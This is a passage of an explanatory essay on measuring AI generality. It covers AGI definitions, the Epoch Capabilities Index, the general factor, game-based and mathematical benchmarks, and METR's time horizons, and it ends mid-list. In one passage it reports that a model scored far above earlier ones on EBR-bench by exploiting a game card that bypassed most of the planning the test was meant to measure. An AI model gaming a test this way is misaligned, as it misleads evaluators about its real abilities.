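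According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses, while one above the median on all ten can match at least half of the people in the sample. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People's abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and scores that follow a bell curve, only about 9% of people would pass, and the rest would count as having a significant weakness. Chen and colleagues could fairly object that this test holds machines to a standard that most people with general intelligence don't meet.

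The framework also needed tests that did not exist, so Google DeepMind ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, from 17 March to 16 April. Burnell and colleagues invited tests of the five abilities for which they thought existing tests were weakest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Prizes totalled $200,000, including $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

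Eros Innovation's press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes one of those four, a test called GAUGE that covers mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. Its designers, who tried it on eight models, treat these as separate skills because a model can correctly report that it is unsure and then act as if it were certain. Measuring both is useful because an exam that gives no credit for leaving a question blank cannot detect the difference.

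The competition produced new tests, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a complete profile of any real system. In November it released another test, a set of 544 prompts for checking how reliable language models are (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity’s First Exam*). Hendrycks and colleagues' profile is therefore still more informative about real models, even though Google DeepMind's protocol is more careful.

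### Do human categories suit machines?

Psychologists found the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities by studying how people differ. As with the bar exam, a score that indicates a broader ability in people may not do so in a machine. Repeating a long list of digits is hard for a person but trivial for a computer, so a perfect score would be little evidence that the computer can handle a complicated conversation. The method can also miss an ability that all adults have equally, because their scores would not differ.

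Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that the theory they use is the best-supported theory of human abilities. That justifies starting with the theory, but it does not show that a high score means the same thing in a machine as in a person.

Burnell and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as generating images directly. They call their list a starting point and say that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects performance on real tasks. They describe what a system should be able to do without specifying how. For example, the human division between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to a machine, so they would test how well the machine keeps track of information over time.

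The choice of categories has a large effect on the score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory as Hendrycks and colleagues but bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability, so a system that scored perfectly on every cognitive task and zero on sensory and motor ability would get 50%. Even merging two categories changes the score. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% instead of 57%.

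### Notes, search engines and other aids

Some current models compensate for their poor memory by taking in a huge amount of text at once, such as all the code for a program, and others by searching the web or a company's files. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. In their view, rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience, and a search engine can't replace remembering a private conversation. They would prefer a module that continually adjusted the model's internal settings to reflect what had happened.

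Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use it in that form and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They acknowledge that if a system looks up historical events on the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison have the same tools.

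Their approach is better for judging what a system can do, while the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues is better for finding out why it fails. The two may also be more similar than they seem, because nearly all of the memory tasks in the 2025 definition are scored on results. A system that kept excellent notes could name the person its user introduced yesterday, and a grader would have to give it the points. People who object to notes are then predicting that notes will fail over longer periods, which evaluators can check by asking the system again after a month.

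The amount of help from the user also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the 2025 definition excludes independent action but does not state whether performing when prompted is enough. A model that recalls its user's preferences only when she reminds it to check its notes is much less useful than one that applies them unasked. At least one of the memory tasks requires the model to apply preferences unprompted, but a general rule on prompting would make the totals easier to interpret.

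### Who sits the test?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100%, their standard for a "well-educated adult", represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not someone who merely has a degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, and some cannot keep a beat. If they would score 85%, a machine that scores 85% already equals them on average, although it is 15 points short of AGI. The examples are also specific to English, as the researchers acknowledge, so a well-educated speaker of another language might do badly for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

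Burnell and colleagues would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). They want a wide range of people who also have the knowledge adults usually need for real tasks. This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves out many intelligent adults. It also raises the standard, because a machine that beats 60% of all adults on a written test might beat only 50% of those who finished school.

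Sample size matters most at the highest percentiles. Burnell and colleagues' strongest example is a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty. In a sample of 100 people, a single participant could decide that result, while a sample of 1,000 would have about ten people above that percentile. Even then, the researchers say, evaluators should investigate further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

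### When the component tests reach their ceilings

Some parts of the profile are already saturated. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics in 2025, so the newer models that prove famous theorems cannot score higher. This is less of a problem here than on FrontierMath, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has reached an educated adult's level, not which system is best. Full marks can still show this if the test was hard enough.

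Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword questions or use new ones, in case a developer has trained the system on similar questions. They also expect their definition to outlast ordinary benchmarks because it specifies tasks, and graders can switch to a better test of a task when an old one is no longer useful. Burnell and colleagues rely on private questions and a variety of formats.

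Replacing the questions makes scores from different years harder to compare. If one grader gives a model 57% in 2025 and another gives its successor 90% on different questions in 2028, some of the improvement may come from an easier test or a more generous grader. To isolate the real progress, the second grader would have to test the old model on the new questions, but its developer may have withdrawn it by then.

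## Combining many tests into one scale

Testers can replace an old test with a new one and still keep a continuous record, as long as some models take both. Epoch AI uses such overlaps in its Epoch Capabilities Index to place hundreds of models on one scale. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

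### Ability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

- *C* is the model's ability, which is also its score on the index.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability.

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As ability increases beyond that point, the expected score climbs steeply at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%.

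Two equally difficult benchmarks can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark better separates models of similar ability, but it covers a narrower range and so saturates sooner.

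A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that best reproduce the models' scores, and it can do this even when most of the possible scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The test scores determine only relative positions. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, just as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water.

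### Linking an old test to a new one

Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.2. Model A takes only the old test, Model C takes only the new one, and both score 50%. We can't yet compare the models, because the new test may be much harder.

Model B takes both tests and scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. Rearranging the formula gives *C* − *D* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α, where *p* is the score. This places B 10 points above the old test's difficulty, which equals A's ability, and 10 points below the new test's difficulty, which equals C's ability. C is therefore 20 points above A, although the two never answered the same question.

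The link depends on B's scores being accurate. If B had seen some of the old questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, B would really be only 5 points above A, and C only 15 points above A. Contamination on the old test would have made the progress from A to C look a third larger than it was. Using many linking models reduces this risk, unless all of them were trained on the same leaked questions. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and similar effects.

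### Why a saturated test says little

If model C took the old test, we would expect it to score 98%, and we could learn little about its ability from that score. On a curve with slope α, one extra point of ability raises the expected score by α*p*(1 − *p*). With a slope of 0.2, this is 5 percentage points for a model scoring 50%, but only 0.4 for a model scoring 98%.

Chance also affects scores less near the ceiling, which partly offsets this. The variance of the score on a single right-or-wrong question is *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians measure the information in a question by squaring the effect of ability on the expected score and dividing by the variance, which gives α²*p*(1 − *p*). The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, so a tester would need about 13 times as many questions to locate the stronger model as precisely as the weaker one.

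Small faults in a test also matter much more near the top of its score range. Based on this test alone, a model's estimated gain would be 3.5 index points if its score rose from 98% to 99%, but only 0.2 if it rose from 50% to 51%. One wrong answer in the key to a 100-question test could produce either change.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, makes the same comparison with measuring instruments, which are sensitive only within a certain range. The problem is just as bad at the bottom of the range. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the models they had scored close to zero on them. Saturated benchmarks are still needed to place older models on the scale.

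### Where the models stand

The table gives index scores for some leading models. The scores up to Claude Fable 5 come from data Epoch AI used in September 2026. The last score is from Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which puts Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8.

| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
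| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 | – |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the index which is better. The index is much more informative over longer periods. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, while a gain of about the same size, from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, took 15. GPT-5.1 ranked first of 146 models when it came out in November 2025 and 70th of 247 by December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*.

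Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. At 14 points a year, the leading models take less than a year to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML. This helps explain why so many benchmarks saturate within two years.

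The September trend line implied a best score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored near the top of that range, so progress has not slowed by this measure. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without a new test.

### What one number leaves out

A single scale assumes that a model which is better at one thing tends to be better at everything. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true and that they chose one number for simplicity. The scale still fits the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average *R*² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

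The errors follow a pattern across developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimising for different abilities.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field. There is also some evidence that makers of freely downloadable models train more aggressively for the benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

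Ho and colleagues also compared models' scores on their index with the length of the tasks that the models can complete, and found a close correlation (*R*² = 0.85). This suggests that the index measures more than performance on its own tests. But almost anything that improves with each generation of models would correlate with the index to some extent.

### Rating what each question demands

The index can show that a benchmark is hard for models, but not why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to explain failures as well as predict them by first identifying the abilities each question requires.

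*Scales++* (2025), which borrows their method, describes how the rating works. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each question and rates it from 0 to 5 on 18 written rubrics, which cover abilities and kinds of knowledge such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, social cognition and natural science. Each rating reflects how much that ability or knowledge contributes to answering correctly. A question about fitting furniture into a van might get 4 for spatial reasoning and 0 for natural science.

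Zhou and colleagues then place the AI systems on the same scales, which gives each system a profile of abilities instead of a single score. If a system usually succeeds on questions that demand up to level 3 in spatial reasoning and usually fails above that, its spatial ability is about 3. A demand level is meant to stay the same whichever systems take the test, unlike a benchmark's difficulty in the index, which depends on the models that have taken it.

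Finally, Zhou and colleagues train an "assessor", a program that predicts whether a system will answer a question correctly, based on the question's demand levels and how hard the answer is to guess. They report that it predicts well on new questions, including those from tasks and benchmarks it was not trained on. An average score is much less useful for such predictions because it doesn't show which questions a system would get wrong.

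The ratings can also reveal poor construct validity. If most questions in a supposed mathematics test get high ratings for reading and low ones for quantitative reasoning, it is mainly a reading test. But the method depends on ratings from GPT-4o, a now old model that may not identify what makes the hardest questions hard. The profile is also limited to the abilities its rubrics cover, and none of the 16 in *Scales++* covers long-term memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

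### The general factor

The idea of a general factor goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If AI models show the same pattern, people may take the index as a measure of the models' general intelligence.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the pattern in the scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, but he could calculate all 28 correlations between pairs of eight benchmarks. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.82.

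He then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination, called the first component, explained 90% of the variance for 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%.

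Much of the 90% could reflect progress over time. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Later models are likewise better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the linear trend with release date, the first component still explained 77%. Release dates therefore don't fully explain the general factor, but models released in the same month also differ in size and training, which could raise or lower all their scores together. The five benchmarks are also similar in form, so we would expect a larger general factor than in a varied set of human tests.

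### Did the factor fall?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. He divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, without GPQA.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
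| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appeared, separating models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a lot. But he had only four models for that period, and acknowledges that the result can't be confirmed statistically. It is hardly evidence at all. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would typically explain around 60% of the variance, because so few points nearly always lie roughly along some line.

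Saturation could also have shrunk the factor, even if the models' abilities were as closely related as before. When all the leading models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences between them are largely due to chance, and chance differences on one test do not correlate with those on another.

The earlier fall is better evidence. With all five benchmarks included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, each with seven models. Krakauer attributes this to developers taking different approaches, such as extra training on code. Seven models is a small sample, though, and the change came before the first reasoning models. When he pooled the models from all periods, the four-benchmark figure stayed above 90%. His permutation tests, which compare the results with those from randomly shuffled scores, never confirmed a second factor.

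After removing the first component, he also finds that the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks average −0.24, which he interprets as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But the first component is close to a plain average of the five scores, so what is left for each model must add up to about zero. Five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off. The individual correlations are more interesting. MATH and GPQA are still positively correlated, as are GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate.

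### Intelligence or achievement?

A much larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), which Krakauer describes, covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. This is probably a better estimate than Krakauer's because the sample was larger and the study compared models at one point in time instead of following them over several years.

Ilić and Gignac thought the scores showed achievement rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Ilić and Gignac found that the scores matched crystallised intelligence well but gave little evidence of fluid intelligence. François Chollet would agree, since he also separates skill from intelligence.

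That was a reasonable interpretation of the models and benchmarks of the time. It is less certain now that the best models do so well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A new study could include such games alongside tests of knowledge. If the same models did best on both, "achievement" would be too narrow a name for the factor.

Even then, the factor need not be a single ability inside the models. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. Training language models on much the same text could also produce a general factor.

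### What the factor would show about AGI

Krakauer thinks that saying AI is approaching AGI should mean that, in these correlations, one component is coming to account for performance on every task. He concludes that AI is moving away from AGI, towards many specialised abilities that work together. His argument relies too heavily on correlations, because they describe how models differ from one another and don't depend on how good the models are.

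Subtracting 30 percentage points from every model's score on every test would leave the correlations, and therefore the general factor, unchanged. The weak models of 2023 had a very strong general factor, but few people would call them more general than the models of 2026. If several systems could do everything a person can do, the differences between their scores might be mostly chance, and the general factor would then disappear even though the case for AGI would be at its strongest.

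An ability that all the models lack would not affect the factor either. If none of them could remember yesterday's conversation, they would all score zero on a memory test, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. A factor could therefore explain 95% of the variance across the tests without reflecting the gap that mattered most to an employer.

A strong factor would show that a model's breadth comes from more than separately trained skills. If models that did better on mathematics also did better on tasks their developers had not trained them for, scores on some tests would be a reasonable guide to performance on others. This would be some evidence against Alison Gopnik's claim that nothing has general intelligence, but it would not show that any model has reached human level.

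The scale would need a human level to show that, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has none. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, tries to add people to the scale, but some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty rating fits both. The post therefore gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one, which again raises the question of how far a system can fall short in any one of them and still count as AGI.

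## Tests that are renewed, generated or have no known answer

A scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index needs a steady supply of tests that the best models have not mastered. Researchers have tried to create such tests by replacing questions as they age, generating new tasks, making models compete with each other, and setting problems that nobody has solved.

### Replacing the questions

On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people see a current model's answers and try to write questions it gets wrong. *Dynabench* (2021) reports, based on two earlier projects, that this gets harder as models improve. In one, writers eventually fooled the model less than a tenth of the time. In the other, writers took longer to produce each usable question when the model was stronger, and people also did worse on the resulting questions.

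The questions also depend on which model the writers are trying to fool. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that such questions may overemphasise rare cases and a few of that model's weaknesses. If a model mishandles double negatives, for example, writers might produce thousands of questions containing them. The next model could then score much higher because its developer had fixed one unusual fault.

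LiveBench draws its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and software marks the answers. It replaces about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole test turns over in about six months, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind record scores.

Developers can't train a model on questions that don't exist yet. But LiveBench publishes its questions, so a model released this month may have been trained on those from four months ago. New questions, like hidden ones, do not prevent saturation.

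New questions make scores from different dates hard to compare, as with the ability profiles of Hendrycks and colleagues. If a test replaces a sixth of its original questions each month, the January and April versions share half their questions, and the January and July versions share none. *LiveBench* (2024) describes questions that become harder over time, so a flat score could hide real progress.

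Even a small repair to a test can affect comparisons. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of whether models learn from practice. A model plays an obscure board game ten times while keeping notes, and its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of its last two games. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models by exploiting a card that bypasses much of the planning. Epoch banned the card in September, after checking that the ban made little difference to several other leading models. But the people in the human comparison played before the ban, and the best of them used the card, so the human scores may be a little too high for a fair comparison with newer models.

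The test has still helped show whether models can learn on the job. When Epoch AI launched it in July, scores hardly rose with practice. Epoch reported that even a detailed strategy guide helped models reach only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives in one setting when it had ten games to learn from instead of two. Notes can therefore support some learning, at least over ten plays of one game.

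### Generating games

Software can produce new tasks faster than people can write them. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on "all conceivable human games", meaning any game people might design for other people to play. They argue that people invent games partly to practise the skills they need in life, so a system that could match people at learning any of these games would have a broad range of human abilities.

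Their first version has 100 games, based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. A language model selects titles that suit short sessions, and a second model writes a simplified version of each. A person then plays each game and asks for corrections. This takes about half an hour per game, much less work than designing games by hand, as the ARC Prize Foundation does for ARC-AGI-3. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of the games private and can add more as new titles come out.

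The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then played all 100. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused each game every second while they chose their next moves. With the median human score on each game set to 100, the best model's geometric mean across the games was 8.5.

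As with GPT-5's ability profile, the geometric mean depends heavily on the lowest scores. Models scored below 1 on 30% to 40% of the games, and the researchers raised those scores to 1. For example, a model that scored 1 on 35 of 100 games and 27 on the rest would have a geometric mean of about 8.5 and an ordinary mean of about 18. Replacing the lowest scores with 0.1 instead would reduce the geometric mean to about 3.8. The gap with humans is large on all of these measures, but "8.5% of human level" is imprecise because it depends on the type of average and the minimum score chosen.

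Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They struggled most with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. All seven models are now old. Newer models have improved enormously on ARC-AGI-3, so they would probably score much higher on these games too.

An endless supply of games can still lack variety. The first 100 are mostly casual games that a language model can program and a person can learn in two minutes. None could show whether a system can pursue a plan for a month, and neither could another thousand of the same kind. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they have sampled only a small part of the range of games, and they want to add longer ones with more social reasoning. A developer could also train a model on similar artificial games, as with ARC-AGI-3.

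### Playing against each other

When models compete directly, the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Kaggle's Game Arena began with chess. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google presented such games as tests of long-term planning and promised to keep adding models and games. By early 2026, Game Arena had added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to find out who is secretly working against the group. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the Werewolf leaderboard in January.

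Game Arena has its own rating for Werewolf, but the Elo system used in chess shows how relative ratings work. If two players have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. No rating is the highest possible, because a stronger player can always come along and beat the current leader.

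But as on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only the differences between ratings affect the prediction. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same. A model could also rank first at Werewolf while playing worse than casual human players. To give the ratings a fixed meaning, the organisers would need to include people, or a program that never changes, among the players.

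Some games also limit what ratings can measure. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, so their ratings cannot separate them, even if one is more capable in other ways.

### Problems nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

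In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Under Erdős's conjecture, the extra exponent would shrink towards zero as *n* grows. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The difference is tiny for small numbers of points but grows without limit.

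In September an OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down in finite time (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). In October the company announced a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a thin needle needs to turn around. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. In December it published a computer-checked proof by one of its models that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The counterexamples are "exotic" spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly.

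Most people cannot use the systems that produced these results. The Navier–Stokes proof and the unit distance result each came from an internal model, and the model behind the December papers is also unreleased, as MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) reports. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. These results show what AI can do at OpenAI, but they don't show what a subscriber can do with GPT-6 Astra in a few hours.

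Announcements are also a poor guide to how often a system succeeds. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August, it said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general, and adds that outsiders often cannot tell how much human experts helped.

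*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses these objections by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he thought worthy of a paper in a leading journal. Five models worked on each one without human help or internet access, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra settled two (3%). The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

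Astra's lead of two problems out of 68 was not just luck, though a lead that small would normally not be enough to rank one model above another. When the researchers repeated the test, Astra settled one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. With more attempts and larger budgets, which cost over $220,000 altogether, it settled five of the 68, including an Erdős question from 1931.

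The 3% figure probably understates what newer models can do. It will also become harder to update, because published solutions can enter the training data of later models. Testers will then have to remove the solved problems, so the benchmark will shrink as models solve more problems.

### Checked proofs and graded answers

On the original FrontierMath benchmark, a grader compares a model's final answer with an answer key, so a model can get credit for a correct answer even if its reasoning is faulty. FrontierMath Erdős has no key and instead requires a model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes a false success very unlikely, but a model may fail because it cannot translate a correct argument into Lean. Some proofs also depend on standard results that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

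A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from what the accompanying paper proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

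Similarly, the Lean proof for the December result shows that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, but it takes a different route from the papers and doesn't cover their other claims, such as that infinitely many exotic spheres exist (IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*). For the unit distance problem, mathematicians checked the proof first, and a Lean version followed (plby, in *Erdos90*).

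First Proof, another test, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. As OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes, it is hard to know whether an answer is right without expert review. In the second round, 30 referees assessed 39 attempts by four AI systems for correctness, originality and clarity, and seven of the ten problems had at least one attempt that passed. Expert review is slower and more subjective than a Lean check, but unlike Lean, referees can consider whether an argument contains a new idea.

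### Do models only recombine?

A sceptic can accept that a model did not copy a solution and still say that it only combined published ideas. The unit distance disproof is a good case to examine because nine mathematicians simplified the proof and gave their views on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

In Erdős's construction, points on a grid represent numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The construction stays within this one number system and uses more and more primes to produce pairs of points at the same distance. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved through a sequence of ever larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, but did not know that they would help with this problem.

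Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. Bloom likewise calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the mathematicians who studied the proof could have found a counterexample with similar effort, if someone had brought them together to look for one.

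A later experiment supports them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro, a weaker model working offline in a harness that coordinates many agents, arrived at the same central structure. But the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so the experiment doesn't show that their system would have picked this conjecture as a promising one to disprove.

Choosing where to look may have been the hardest part. Gowers points out that "look for a counterexample" was a very valuable hint, because most experts believed the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one and had considered number systems of increasing size, but found the approach too daunting to pursue. He warns against calling a proof obvious once someone has found it. Sawin says the idea was easy to miss because the most natural generalisation of Erdős's construction gives essentially the same bound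 in every number system, so there seems to be no reason to try larger ones. Arul Shankar concludes that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

The two sides disagree more about what should count as original than about what the model did. Solving an open problem shows that models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. They may still only recombine known ideas, but that is a much weaker objection to AGI. Gowers notes that proofs that need a long list of hints are also very hard for people to find, so by Chen and colleagues' standard, general intelligence does not require finding such proofs.

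Gowers was relieved in May that the model had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have required a major new idea. The Kakeya result in October, however, was a proof. On the December result, 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that Ciprian Manolescu, a Stanford mathematician, thinks the argument has new ideas and also builds partly on his own work. Nobody has measured how many hints either result would have needed, so it is still uncertain how far models have moved beyond short combinations of known ideas.

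### From mathematics to generality

OpenAI says the unit distance result came from a general-purpose model, not a system built for mathematics. That makes the result better evidence of generality than Deep Blue's victory at chess, since the same model could presumably do many other things, although outsiders could not test it on them.

Unsolved problems are also a strange test of human-level ability, because no one had solved them when the test began. The results are strong evidence that AI has surpassed most people in mathematics, but failure would not have been evidence either way about whether a system was an AGI.

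These tests also give the system its question. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. In its February research round-up, Anthropic (2026) also argued that evaluation will have to move from testing whether systems can solve problems to testing whether they can decide which ones are worth solving. Nobody can use Lean to check whether a new question is a good one, and mathematicians may need years to find out.

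## Measuring paid work and how long a system can work alone

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well a system does economically valuable work, so a test of that definition needs tasks that employers pay people to do. Few employers would pay for a proof about exotic spheres, for example. The test also has to show whether the system can finish the tasks without a person directing each step.

### Timing tasks with people

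METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expresses a system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR introduced this "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and explains the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

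1. METR hires professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
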